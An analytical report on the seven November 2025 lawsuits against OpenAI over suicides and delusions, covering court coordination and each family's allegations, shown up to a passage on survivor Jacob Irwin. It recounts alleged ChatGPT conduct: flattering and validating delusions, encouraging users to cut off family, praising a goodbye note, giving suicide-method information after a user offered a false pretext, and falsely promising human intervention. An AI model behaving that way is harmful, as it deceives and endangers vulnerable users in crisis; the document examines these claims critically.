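# The seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 over suicides and delusions

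## The seven suits and their course through the courts

On 6 November 2025, two American legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven lawsuits in California against OpenAI, maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the suits are about people who died by suicide, one of them aged 17. In the other three, adults say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. A San Francisco judge combined the seven with five similar cases in February 2026, and by December 2026 the joint proceeding had grown to 33 cases. No trial has been reported in any of them, so the plaintiffs' claims about ChatGPT's effects on users are still allegations.

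The seven suits were filed in November 2025. The litigation got its present name, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, from a court order three months later, in February 2026.

### Who is suing

The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm founded in 2021, began by suing social media companies over harm to young users. The Tech Justice Law Project, which now calls itself Tech Justice Law, is a litigation and advocacy group led by Meetali Jain. Both try to apply ordinary product liability law to software. In October 2024 they filed what they describe as the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company. They represented Megan Garcia, whose son had died by suicide, and sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, along with its two founders and Google. The judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, according to the Center for Humane Technology's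 *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. When the two groups sued OpenAI, their legal theory had therefore survived one early challenge, but no jury had heard it.

OpenAI had already faced a similar suit before November. On 26 August 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and another firm, Edelson, sued the company on behalf of the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16. The Tech Justice Law Project later left that case, and Edelson continued alone.

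Plaintiffs filed four of the seven November cases in Los Angeles County and three in San Francisco. None of the seven people the cases concern lived in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The ages and homes below come from the Tech Justice Law Project's announcement on the day of filing (2025), and the case numbers from the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026).

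| Case | Person harmed | Age | Home | Court (county) | Case number | Death or injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamblin v. OpenAI | Zane Shamblin | 23 | Texas | Los Angeles | 25STCV32382 | Death by suicide |
| Fox v. OpenAI | Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Oregon | Los Angeles | 25STCV32379 | Death by suicide |
| Lacey v. OpenAI | Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Georgia | San Francisco | CGC-25-630808 | Death by suicide |
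| Enneking v. OpenAI | Joshua Enneking | 26 | Florida | San Francisco | CGC-25-630809 | Death by suicide |
| Madden v. OpenAI | Hannah Madden | 32 | North Carolina | Los Angeles | 25STCV32383 | Alleged delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Brooks v. OpenAI | Allan Brooks | 48 | Ontario, Canada | Los Angeles | 25STCV32386 | Alleged delusions |
| Irwin v. OpenAI | Jacob Irwin | 30 | Wisconsin | San Francisco | CGC-25-630811 | Alleged delusions and suicidal thoughts |

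Relatives brought the four death cases: Zane Shamblin's parents, Joe Ceccanti's wife Jennifer "Kate" Fox, Amaurie Lacey's parent Cedric Lacey and Joshua Enneking's mother Karen. A third firm, the Lanier Law Firm, joined the two groups in the Shamblin case. The plaintiffs are suing Altman, OpenAI, Inc. and two affiliated companies, OpenAI OpCo and OpenAI Holdings.

The memorandum that the lawyers filed a week later to have the cases joined is inconsistent on two points. It gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. The announcement has 26, and Hannah Madden is 32, so somebody probably copied the wrong number. The lawyers also listed wrongful death among the claims of Madden and Irwin, who are both alive, but later counted only five wrongful death cases, the four in the table and Adam Raine's. The memorandum only summarises the complaints, which would settle both points.

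### What they claim

A civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what happened, states which legal duties the defendant broke and asks the court for a remedy. These allegations are untested when the complaint is filed. The defendant has not yet answered, no witness has testified under oath, and the plaintiff's lawyers have chosen which parts of a long record to quote.

All seven complaints concern GPT-4o, the trained model that generated ChatGPT's replies during the events in the suits. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024. The lawyers placed all the deaths and injuries in or after April 2025, nearly a year after the release.

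Much of the plaintiffs' argument depends on two of the model's traits, sycophancy and persistent memory. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's own good. Persistent memory is the ChatGPT feature that carries personal details from one conversation into later ones. The plaintiffs allege that these traits fostered psychological dependency, as did ChatGPT's humanlike mannerisms, round-the-clock availability and habit of prolonging conversations. They say all seven people had an "AI-related delusional disorder", which is the lawyers' own term for delusions they blame on chatbot use and not an established diagnosis.

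The plaintiffs make several legal claims on this basis, most of which overlap. The broadest is strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if nobody proves the maker was careless. The plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users of a risk it knew or should have known about. They make the same two allegations in negligence claims, which require proof of carelessness, and add a claim under California's law against unfair business practices.

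The families of the dead also bring wrongful death claims, which compensate relatives for their own loss, and survival actions, which carry on the claims the dead person would have had. All four families also rely on negligence per se, a rule that presumes carelessness when a defendant broke a law meant to prevent that kind of harm. They cite section 401(a) of the California Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. The Shamblins also cite section 192(b), on manslaughter. The cases are civil, so a finding against OpenAI would not be a criminal conviction. Karen Enneking, for example, is asking for money and an injunction, an order that would make OpenAI change its conduct, according to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

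Before trial, OpenAI can file a demurrer, a California defendant's request to dismiss a claim because it would fail in law even if every alleged fact were true. The judge assumes the chats happened as the family describes and decides whether the law offers a remedy. The family must still prove those facts if the claim survives, and may never get the chance if it is dismissed.

### The petition to join the cases

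Without coordination, the seven suits would have run on separate schedules in two counties, and different judges could have ruled differently on the same demurrer. Section 404 of California's Code of Civil Procedure allows coordination, in which one judge takes over suits from several counties, when the suits share a question of fact or law and having a single judge would "promote the ends of justice". The court weighs, among other things, how far the shared questions dominate, how far each case has progressed, the convenience of witnesses, the risk of inconsistent rulings and the chance of a settlement. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, and the judge can send the cases to separate trials.

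On 14 November 2025, eight days after filing, the two law groups and the Lanier firm petitioned to coordinate eight cases, their own seven and Raine. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, later published the petition and the order granting it. The lawyers relied on two California appeals. In one, on about 600 breast implant suits, the appeal court favoured coordination even though the implants, makers and injuries all differed. In the other, the appeal court rejected a trial judge's view that 460 additional suits over defective cars were too individual to manage together. The lawyers argued that the ChatGPT cases looked simpler than either because they involve one product, one version of it and one set of defendants.

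The efficiency argument for coordinating the cases is strong. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to go through terabytes of electronic records. It would make little sense to question the same engineer eight times. But coordination requires that the cases share some questions, not that they have the same answers. The question of whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o properly is common to all the cases, but whether GPT-4o caused a particular death depends on that person's life, health and chats, so one family could lose on that question while another wins.

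The petitioners also expected the defendants to file a demurrer in every case on much the same grounds, probably including the First Amendment. They said that no product liability case over chatbot harm had ever gone to trial and that appeal courts had said very little on the subject. They were also looking into the cases of dozens of other potential claimants, they told the court, so whoever took the eight cases would soon have more.

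### Judge Murphy's order

In December the Judicial Council, which oversees California's courts, assigned a judge to decide the petition (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*). Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court heard argument on 30 January 2026 and granted the petition in a written order dated 3 February.

By that time the eight cases had become twelve. Lawyers had given notice of four more during January:

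- First County Bank v. OpenAI (San Francisco), which the bank brought as executor for Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself
- DeCruise v. OpenAI (San Diego)
- Gray v. OpenAI (Los Angeles)
- Jacquez v. OpenAI (Alameda)

Press reports from that week differ on the number of cases. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives thirteen, but Murphy listed twelve. The extra one may be Knowlton v. OpenAI, which the petitioners had included in a spreadsheet they emailed to the court. Murphy left it out because he had no sign that they had given proper notice. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gives the right number but calls all twelve wrongful death suits, which is wrong because Madden, Brooks and Irwin are alive.

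Murphy classified the cases as complex, recommended San Francisco as the site and stayed all of them until a permanent judge took over. During the stay, nobody could pursue a demurrer or file motions about discovery, the stage at which each side demands documents and testimony from the other. The lawyers still had to confer in good faith over any discovery responses already in dispute.

OpenAI and Altman had supported the petition. Two plaintiffs, the Raines and First County Bank, opposed it. Murphy did not record their reasons, and a search of public reports found no account of them. The Daily Journal refers only to objections from "one plaintiffs' lawyer", which is consistent with two plaintiffs objecting, because Edelson represents both. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Edelson filed the bank's suit.

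The most likely reason is that the Raine case had the most to lose from a stay, since Edelson had filed it ten weeks before the other seven. The petitioners wrote in November that discovery had not begun in any of the eight cases, but by February Murphy was providing for disputes over discovery responses, which suggests that at least one case had moved forward. Edelson may also not have wanted to share control with the firms that brought the petition, one of which had recently left the Raine case. Both explanations are guesses based on the sequence of events.

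OpenAI's position is easier to explain. The company already had a motion for a stay on the court's calendar for 19 February, and Murphy's order gave it the pause without a hearing. It also stood to defend itself once instead of twelve times. OpenAI tried to avoid a parallel case in federal court as well. The estate of Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had sued there in December 2025 over his suicide, and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss that case or pause it in favour of the state proceeding. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He reasoned that the state case was about the killing of Adams and the federal one about Soelberg's own death, and that the risks OpenAI knew of, and so its duty to warn, might differ between the two. A federal judge may therefore rule on some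 of the main questions before the San Francisco court does.

### The proceeding under Judge Schulman

After Murphy's order, the Judicial Council set up the proceeding as JCCP 5431. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (12 March 2026) describes "an initial batch" of ten actions, two fewer than Murphy had approved. By the summer, the permanent judge was Ethan P. Schulman, also of the San Francisco Superior Court.

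The caseload had roughly doubled by then. At a hearing on 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers said that about two dozen suits were pending and that the number could reach 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had also become a defendant. It was not a defendant in any of the eight cases in the original petition, so it must have been added through a later suit or an amended complaint. The seven November plaintiffs are therefore not necessarily suing it.

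Schulman approved a leadership structure that the plaintiffs' lawyers had jointly proposed, with four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a steering committee of six, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), published on 4 August. He warned the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would change the team if they did not. The warning may have been more than routine, since two of the plaintiffs had fought the coordination in January.

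On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases, which it expected to join the proceeding. One came from the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who had died that April. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33 coordinated cases on 1 December. The seven suits of November 2025 now make up about a fifth of the litigation, though they are among the oldest and their lawyers requested the coordination.

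Although the proceeding has grown, the court seems to have decided little of substance. A search of press and legal reports up to early December 2026 found no ruling on a demurrer, no master complaint, no discovery order, no selection of test cases, no trial date and no settlement. Some of these may be on the court's docket but unreported. OpenAI has begun to set out its position in filings that describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service" and not a product, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

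An older California proceeding gives some idea of the usual order and timing of events. In the coordinated suits against Meta, Snap, Google and TikTok over harm to young users, the plaintiffs filed a master complaint containing the allegations common to everyone, and individual plaintiffs attached short forms with their own details. The companies demurred to the master complaint and three of the short forms. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled on that demurrer on 13 October 2023, in *Social Media Cases* (2023). The next step was a series of test trials, in which juries hear a few representative cases so that both sides can judge what the rest are worth. The court set the first for 27 January 2026, according to *California Cases To Watch In 2026* (Atkins, 2026), more than two years after the ruling on the demurrer. The ChatGPT cases have no reported ruling yet.

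## Four deaths: what the families allege

Most public information about the four deaths comes from the families' lawyers. It is most complete for Zane Shamblin, whose parents attached a transcript of his last conversation with ChatGPT to their complaint, so anyone can check the allegations about that night against the text. The accounts below of Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti come from the lawyers' summaries of the complaints. Those summaries quote only a few lines from each person's chats.

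A quoted chat is good evidence of what ChatGPT replied. Relatives can describe how a person changed, but they mostly did not see the chats at the time and cannot know from memory what caused the change. When the lawyers write that ChatGPT "convinced" somebody, they are inferring its effect. Several allegations depend on whether ChatGPT mentioned 988, the US crisis line that anyone can call or text at any hour, or claimed that a human would intervene.

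### Zane Shamblin

Shamblin first used ChatGPT on 3 October 2023, for help with coursework while studying computer science at Texas A&M University. In the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Amended Complaint* (2026), his parents describe the early months as harmless. When he opened a chat that November by asking how it was going, ChatGPT replied that it was just a computer program and had no feelings. He did not use it while he was home for Christmas.

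In August 2023, two months before his first chat with ChatGPT, Shamblin told his parents that he had considered suicide once in high school. He mentioned the same period to ChatGPT on the last night of his life. His parents say that he recovered at university. By the end of 2024 he had anxiety and depression. At a check-up that December, he told his doctor that he was having a hard time, and the doctor prescribed antidepressants, which were still in his system at the autopsy. His parents blame ChatGPT for this decline and argue, without citing a medical source, that medication does not work against the kind of harm it was causing.

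The tone of the chats had begun to change in January 2024. Shamblin wrote that he sometimes struggled with overthinking and had been putting off finding a therapist. ChatGPT encouraged him to go, writing in the loose lower-case style of a text message. OpenAI can cite this exchange as a plain recommendation of professional help, and the Shamblins can cite it to show how much better an older version treated their son. But ChatGPT already had this chatty manner about four months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the new model cannot account for all of it.

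By Halloween 2024, ChatGPT was answering Shamblin in slang with deliberate misspellings. By December, he was calling it "byte" and it was calling him "melon man". His parents attribute this to ChatGPT's persistent memory and the humanlike manner OpenAI gave it. Some of it may have been imitation, since Shamblin wrote in much the same way. Over the same holidays, his family noticed that he no longer wanted to go to the gym with his father and had given up cooking, which he used to love. They did not know how much time he was spending with chatbots.

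How much he used ChatGPT is less certain than his lawyers suggest. They write that he was using AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day, citing a message from his last night. In the transcript, he wrote that he had been on "one chat site" for those hours, but he did not write "every day". Later that night he mentioned stories he had written on "another site" and told ChatGPT that it should see them. He seems to have meant a separate role-play service. He also used ChatGPT heavily, since he complained that night of having thousands of messages to search through. Still, some of the isolation his parents describe may have involved a chatbot that OpenAI did not run.

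Shamblin finished a master's degree in May 2025 without a job lined up. He told his family he was sending out applications but told ChatGPT he was not. In a thread that began on 31 May, he described seeing his mother's name on his phone and running through a panicked checklist of things he might have done wrong. ChatGPT responded as if his parents had often been harsh with him, mentioning judgment and "eggshells". His family's lawyers say nothing in his earlier chats suggested this, and they reproduce affectionate texts between Shamblin and his parents from August 2024 and May 2025. If they are right, ChatGPT invented a history of harshness to explain anxiety he already had.

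He stopped answering his parents' calls on 4 June, and ChatGPT approved of this in nearly all the replies the lawyers quote from the next few weeks. It described keeping his phone on Do Not Disturb as a way of staying in control. When he felt guilty for not even texting his mother on her birthday, it told him he owed nobody his presence. When he let a call from his father ring out, it called that a "power move". The lawyers conclude that ChatGPT convinced him to cut his family off. By their own account, though, he was already avoiding his family because he was ashamed about the job applications. The quoted logs are much stronger evidence that ChatGPT encouraged the silence than that it started it.

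In mid-June his parents saw that his phone's location had not changed for days, and then the battery died. They asked the police to check on him. Officers broke down his door on 17 June and found him at his computer, wearing noise-cancelling headphones. He spoke to his parents while the police were there, which was the last time they heard his voice. ChatGPT later told him that the visit was "violating". It also described his call to his father as an act of grace and wrote with some sympathy about his mother's lack of sleep, but added that he had not owed them the call.

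ChatGPT's replies were mixed again on 4 July, when Shamblin wrote that he was ignoring texts from his brother, sister and grandmother. It offered to help him write one short message to let them know he was alive, but in the same conversation it called his isolation a "lifeboat".

On 2 June Shamblin told ChatGPT that he had thought of suicide every day for about two months. The lawyers count two references to the crisis hotline in the conversation, which lasted almost four hours. They object that ChatGPT otherwise continued the conversation, assuring him that it noticed him, meant what it wrote and was not going anywhere.

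The events of 4 July are harder for OpenAI to explain, and the complaint's account of them rests on quoted chat that needs little interpretation. As Shamblin's messages grew darker, ChatGPT told him that it was letting a human take over, someone trained to support him. When he asked whether it could really do that, it replied that it could not, and that the message "pops up automatically" when a conversation gets heavy. It then invited him to keep talking.

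The last conversation ran from 11:36 p.m. on 24 July until 4:11 a.m. Shamblin was alone and had been drinking. By half past midnight he had told ChatGPT that he had written a goodbye note and made clear that he had with him the means to end his life. ChatGPT joked with him, praised the note, told him that he was ready and wrote that it would not try to change his mind. The lawyers count five times that ChatGPT said it loved him and one mention of 988.

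Shamblin seems to have known he was talking to an AI. He called it a "silicon bro" and remarked that its words were optimised to be the best generated answer. He also wrote that he knew people cared about him. His aunt had driven to his apartment after a month of unanswered texts, and ChatGPT at one point described her visit as love. The transcript contains few lines like that, and none led ChatGPT to suggest that he call her.

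In the parts of the transcript that deal with Shamblin's final preparations, the first safety message of the night came at 4:08 a.m. It repeated a promise of a trained human that had proved false three weeks earlier, on 4 July, when ChatGPT told him that nobody was there. He therefore had particular reason to ignore it. Shamblin sent nearly the same goodbye six times in under three minutes. The first five times he got the promise, once together with the 988 number and a line telling him that there was still a path forward. The sixth time he got an affectionate farewell, and he died shortly afterwards. The near-repeats may be edits of a single message, because the log has a similar run of them earlier in the night, but even then the safeguard worked five times in a row and failed on almost the same words.

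His parents' lawyers sometimes claim more than the transcript supports. They write that he was trying to talk himself out of suicide when he mentioned his younger brother's graduation. In context, he was saying how proud he was of his brother, and the remark could as easily express regret. ChatGPT's reply, that missing the graduation was "just timing", is bad on either reading. The lawyers also call his last message a plea, which is their interpretation.

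A few allegations do not seem to be about Shamblin. In the section on negligence, the lawyers write that ChatGPT gave him detailed technical instructions for suicide, and they refer to "vulnerable minor users like Zane", although he was 23. Tech Justice Law repeats the claim about instructions on its page for the case, but the lawyers' month-by-month account of his chats describes encouragement and no instructions. They most likely reused wording from a case about a teenager, perhaps that of Adam Raine, whose original complaint one of these firms helped write. The error does not weaken the transcript, but OpenAI could easily use it to criticize the complaint.

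Alicia Shamblin learned of her son's death when a funeral home called. His roommate then texted her that the detective should look at her son's ChatGPT history. She had heard of ChatGPT only as something people used for schoolwork and résumés. The police still had his phone, so she got into his college email account, reset his ChatGPT password and found the conversations. The exported chat has a "last updated" date of 16 September 2025, more than seven weeks after he died, probably because someone opened or exported it then. Comparing it with OpenAI's copy should settle any doubt about the text.

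### Amaurie Lacey

Lacey started by asking ChatGPT everyday questions and getting help with schoolwork, according to the announcement the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) issued on the day of filing. Later he began to confide in it about what the lawyers call his deepening depression and his thoughts of suicide. They do not say when he started using ChatGPT, and they describe no diagnosis, treatment or earlier episode. "Deepening" implies that he was already depressed when he began to confide in ChatGPT, but it leaves open whether he was depressed before he started using it.

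The period of heavy use seems to have been short. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes weeks of growing dependence, during which he withdrew from other activities and from people, but gives no hours or message counts. His family presumably saw the withdrawal. The lawyers infer that ChatGPT caused it, which is difficult to prove because depression by itself often makes teenagers withdraw.

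The lawyers quote a reply from this period in which ChatGPT told Lacey that he was not "broken or hopeless" and that it was there to talk about anything, without judgment. Taken alone, this was a kind reply to an unhappy 17-year-old, but the lawyers object that ChatGPT did not encourage him to confide in family or friends and did not end the conversation.

On 1 June 2025 Lacey started four separate chats. In the last, which began at 4:18 p.m., he asked about a method of suicide. ChatGPT hesitated at first, but after he gave an innocent reason for one of his questions, it thanked him for clearing that up and gave him the instructions. It then answered a further question in detail and asked whether he had a specific situation in mind. He replied by naming the method. The lawyers say that even then no alert went out and no person intervened. They write that he died that night using what ChatGPT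 had told him. Tech Justice Law gives the date of death as 2 June, which fits if he died after midnight.

These are the most direct allegations in the four cases, because the lawyers connect particular ChatGPT answers to the way Lacey died. They also suggest a defence: ChatGPT hesitated, and Lacey got past the hesitation by giving it a false, innocent explanation. The family's best reply is that he abandoned that explanation later in the same chat, and by then ChatGPT had every reason to stop. If persistent memory had also carried his earlier talk of suicide into that afternoon's conversation, the explanation was never very believable.

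Lacey deleted most of his conversations, so the surviving ones can't show that ChatGPT never gave him a crisis number or told him to talk to his father. The one from that afternoon, which ChatGPT had titled "Joking and Support", was among the few he kept. The passages the lawyers quote from it don't mention a crisis line or claim that a human would take over. The deleted conversations might contain such advice, or more exchanges like the last. If OpenAI still has copies, the family's lawyers can ask for them in discovery.

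His family knew he used ChatGPT and thought it was helping him. They found the conversation while looking for an explanation of his death.

### Joshua Enneking

The Social Media Victims Law Center writes that Enneking, of Florida, began using ChatGPT to cope with anxiety, suicidal thoughts and a struggle with his gender identity. This contradicts a general statement in the same announcement that all seven people started with ordinary tasks such as schoolwork, recipes or writing. On his own lawyers' account, ChatGPT therefore cannot have been the origin of his suicidal thoughts, though it could have made them worse. The lawyers add that ChatGPT knew his mental health history, presumably meaning that he had described it in the chats.

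They don't say when he started using ChatGPT or how much he used it, only that it became a trusted confidant over time. They say he once asked it to insult him, and it produced a vicious insult about self-pity. A friend who knew that he was suicidal would have refused. In the last weeks of his life, they allege, it gave him, at his request, detailed information about obtaining and using the means by which he died. They quote only a fragment of that exchange, which doesn't show whether ChatGPT resisted at any point or whether he explained why he was asking.

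Enneking's case differs from the others in its allegation about human review. He asked ChatGPT what it would take for OpenAI's reviewers to report a chat. It replied that escalation to the authorities was rare and usually only for "imminent plans with specifics". On 3 August 2025, several hours before he died, he described such a plan to ChatGPT, then sent a message as he completed each step. According to the lawyers, he waited hours for help, but none came.

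The question, the answer and the later messages are all quoted from the chat, but his motive is inferred. The lawyers believe he was asking for help in the only way he thought would work, which is plausible because the messages he sent closely match the answer he got. He could also have asked to find out whether anybody would interrupt him, though he would then have had little reason to send the details he believed would bring somebody.

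They go too far, however, in writing of ChatGPT's "promised help", because the reply they quote only described when a report might be made, and qualified that with "rare" and "usually". Their argument is stronger without a promise. Enneking had learned from ChatGPT that a certain kind of message might bring help, he sent that kind of message for hours, and they say OpenAI did nothing. They do not quote any reply in which ChatGPT gave him a crisis line, but they also do not say that it never did.

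His death has since become part of a second lawsuit. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, as The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026) reports, and the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, singled out Enneking's case. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT never stopped engaging with Enneking although he often discussed suicide, and that OpenAI never alerted the authorities to his plans. The state's interest adds more political weight than evidence, because Uthmeier was probably relying on the same chats and the state is itself suing the company. But OpenAI's records should show whether it alerted the authorities.

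The lawyers' summary leaves out how his mother, Karen Enneking, came to read the chats and what she had noticed beforehand. It draws almost entirely on the chat logs and includes hardly any recollections from relatives.

### Joe Ceccanti

Ceccanti's case differs from the other three, and most of it happened in front of his wife, Kate Fox. The couple were trying to create a nature-based sanctuary for people in need. He was one of ChatGPT's earliest users and at first had no trouble with it, according to Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. He used it to develop prompts to help look after the land and build a community.

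His lawyers mention no mental illness before this. They describe a sociable man who worked at a shelter and was known for his warmth. But they also say he was becoming isolated and his circle of friends was shrinking as he came to treat ChatGPT as a confidant rather than a tool, so loneliness may have come first. A plaintiff's summary that mentions no psychiatric history is weak evidence that there was none. His medical records, which OpenAI will certainly request, would be much better evidence.

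Fox's lawyers say the change began when GPT-4o arrived. ChatGPT started to answer as a sentient being called "SEL" and addressed Ceccanti as "Joy". It told him that his solution to a paradox about time was "a monumental achievement". He came to believe that he had broken mathematics and physics, and the conversations turned to AI deities. Eventually, both his prompts and ChatGPT's replies became a mixture of symbols, gibberish and poetry. The lawyers do not date any of these chats, so it is hard to judge how soon the change followed GPT-4o's arrival.

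At home, Fox saw her husband stop looking after himself, and his speech became hard to follow. He lost his job at the shelter and was relieved to have more time for ChatGPT. When she told him she was worried, he told ChatGPT that she thought he was being brainwashed. In the reply quoted by the Social Media Victims Law Center, ChatGPT called his concern for her "valid" and ended by assuring him that it was there. The lawyers present this as ChatGPT siding with the delusion, but they cut the quotation in two places, and the missing words could make the reply look better or worse.

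Ceccanti abruptly stopped using ChatGPT at his wife's urging. He then had what the lawyers call withdrawal symptoms, followed by a breakdown in which he did not recognise himself or her, and doctors hospitalised him against his will. The order of events alone does not show whether stopping set off the breakdown or whether he was already so ill that it would have happened anyway.

He improved briefly after leaving hospital, but then went back to ChatGPT and gave up therapy. A friend helped him stop again. Soon afterwards he had another crisis, and a behavioural health centre took him in for evaluation and released him within hours. He died after that release. Tech Justice Law says he died immediately afterwards, but the interval is unclear from the earlier announcement.

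By this account, Ceccanti had stopped using ChatGPT before he died, and health professionals had seen him within hours or days of his death. The lawyers quote no conversation about suicide, and no message in which ChatGPT gave a crisis line or offered to connect him with a human. They allege that ChatGPT fed a delusion until he had a mental breakdown, and that he never recovered. They still rely on the same law against aiding suicide as in the other three cases, where the alleged chats fit it far more easily.

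Fox saw ChatGPT become important to her husband while he was alive, and she begged him to stop using it. She learned from the logs what she hadn't seen of the conversations, including what he had been telling ChatGPT about her.

### How the four accounts compare

| Person | Why he started | Mental health before or early in his use | Crisis line or human help in the quoted chats | Last alleged use |
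|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | Coursework, October 2023 | Suicidal thoughts in high school | 988 or a hotline at least three times; false promises of a human on two dates | Up to his death |
| Amaurie Lacey | Everyday questions and schoolwork | Depression, start unclear | None quoted | The afternoon before he died |
| Joshua Enneking | To cope with distress | Anxiety and suicidal thoughts | A reply about when reviewers report chats | The hours before he died |
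| Joe Ceccanti | A community project | None described | None quoted | Stopped before his death |

The lawyers quote some version of "I'm here" from ChatGPT in the Shamblin, Lacey and Ceccanti cases. A crisis counsellor who used the same words could also call someone, or notice that a person had stopped eating or sleeping, and would normally try to bring in family. In the quoted chats, ChatGPT mostly offered more conversation with itself. Shamblin and Enneking each asked directly whether a human could become involved. These exchanges are among the most damaging in the four cases, because they suggest that both men had at least considered outside help, and neither got any from OpenAI.

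In the families' accounts, Shamblin had considered suicide before he used ChatGPT, and Enneking turned to it because he was already struggling. Their cases do not fit Fortune's (2025) summary of the seven suits, which described them as claiming that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusions "even when they had no prior mental health issues". Of the four who died, Ceccanti fits that description best, but whether it is true of him depends on records that are not public.

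The lawyers also apply the label "AI-related delusional disorder" to all four men, but only the account of Ceccanti describes delusions. Shamblin joked about talking to a machine, and nothing in the quoted chats suggests that Lacey or Enneking held false beliefs. The families of these three men allege that ChatGPT deepened a suicidal crisis and, in two of the cases, supplied practical information. Those allegations are serious without the label, which a defence expert would find easy to attack.

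The four cases resemble each other partly because the same two groups of lawyers chose them all and picked the quotations to support one theory about one product. The repeated patterns are good evidence that ChatGPT could respond in these ways to people in danger, but they cannot show how often it did, or how many people in similar danger it persuaded to call someone for help.

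## Three survivors: what they allege

The lawyers' label "AI-related delusional disorder" fits the three survivors better than it fits most of the people who died. Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks each describe a belief that took over their lives, and each alleges that ChatGPT supplied or strengthened it. Irwin's and Brooks's amended complaints quote the chats at length, including some full replies. Public information about Madden comes mostly from her lawyers' summaries, which are much shorter.

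Irwin and Brooks had used ChatGPT for about two years without trouble, and their lawyers write that it then changed without warning. The release of GPT-4o alone cannot explain the change, because it came a year before either man's crisis. The lawyers point to April 2025, when OpenAI expanded persistent memory and released an update that it soon withdrew as too sycophantic. Brooks's episode began in May, after the withdrawal, so that update can't fully explain it.

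### Jacob Irwin

Irwin, who lives in Wisconsin and is autistic, had worked in cybersecurity for six years. He started using ChatGPT in 2023 for coding and research and began paying for it in March 2024. He also used it to plan a family holiday and his sister's baby shower. In his amended complaint, the Social Media Victims Law Center says he sent 10 to 20 messages a day in early 2025, all about work, even though he had been through a painful breakup in December 2024.

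In April 2025 he began asking about string theory and quantum physics. When he submitted a theory, ChatGPT nearly always agreed with it and praised him. By 18 May he was telling his mother, Dawn Gajdosik, that he had discovered how to travel faster than light. He called the project ChronoDrive and called ChatGPT his "AI brother". He also came to believe that his inventions could cure his sick grandfather, and ChatGPT helped him draw up a timetable for a full recovery by 2035–2037.

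Irwin had doubts. When he asked how new his theory was, ChatGPT told him that he was "what historical figures will study". In another reply it told him that they had "hammered it from every angle" and that his paper held up. The second reply was worse than flattery because it claimed that the paper had been tested, and Irwin, who was not a physicist, could not easily tell whether any rigorous testing had taken place.

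He once told ChatGPT about a talk with his mother that had "grounded" him. ChatGPT replied that he was in the middle of "a cosmic symphony" and that his mother had looked at him as if he were still 12. The lawyers shorten this exchange so much in their announcement that she seems to have punished him, but in the complaint, the talk had steadied him and ChatGPT's reply worked against that.

He sent 467 messages on 18 and 19 May and 1,460 on 21 and 22 May, about one every two minutes for 48 hours. The lawyers present these numbers as a measure of what ChatGPT was doing to him. But people in a manic episode often sleep very little and talk a great deal, so the counts are better evidence of when he declined than of why. Other figures in the complaint are inconsistent or unexplained. The lawyers give his normal use as both five messages a day and 10 to 20. They put the total at just over 3,505,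 although five a day for two years would exceed that before the crisis began. They also count 1,298 occasions on which ChatGPT validated his delusions, without explaining who counted or how.

Irwin released his paper on 24 May, his thirtieth birthday. His family noticed him pacing and talking to himself at his birthday party. Two days later his mother took him to an emergency room, and the Mayo Clinic admitted him for "mania/psychosis". He signed himself out within a day. On the way home he tried to open the car door on a busy highway, and his family had to hold him back. He later squeezed his mother tightly around the neck while hugging her. He had never been aggressive with her before, according to his lawyers.

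| Admitted (2025) | Left | Nights | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Within 24 hours | 1 | Voluntary; left against medical advice |
| 28 May | 12 June | 15 | Involuntary |
| 28 June | 3 July | 5 | Believed he was a computer directed by AI |
| 25 July | 26 August | 32 | Returned to inpatient treatment |

These stays add up to 53 nights, or 57 days counting the days of both arrival and departure. The lawyers claim 63 days. They may have left out a stay or miscounted, and the hospital bills should show the correct total.

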